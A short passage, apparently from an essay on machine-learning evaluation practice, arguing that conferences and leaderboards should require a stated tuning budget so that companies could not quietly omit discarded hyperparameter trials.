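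Conferences and leaderboards could cover more of these claims by refusing results that do not state a tuning budget. They could not verify every answer, but the requirement would make hiding trials riskier. A company can now leave out its discarded settings without saying anything false. If it had to state how many settings it tried, it could hide the discarded ones only by lying, and any employee who had seen the logs could expose the lie.
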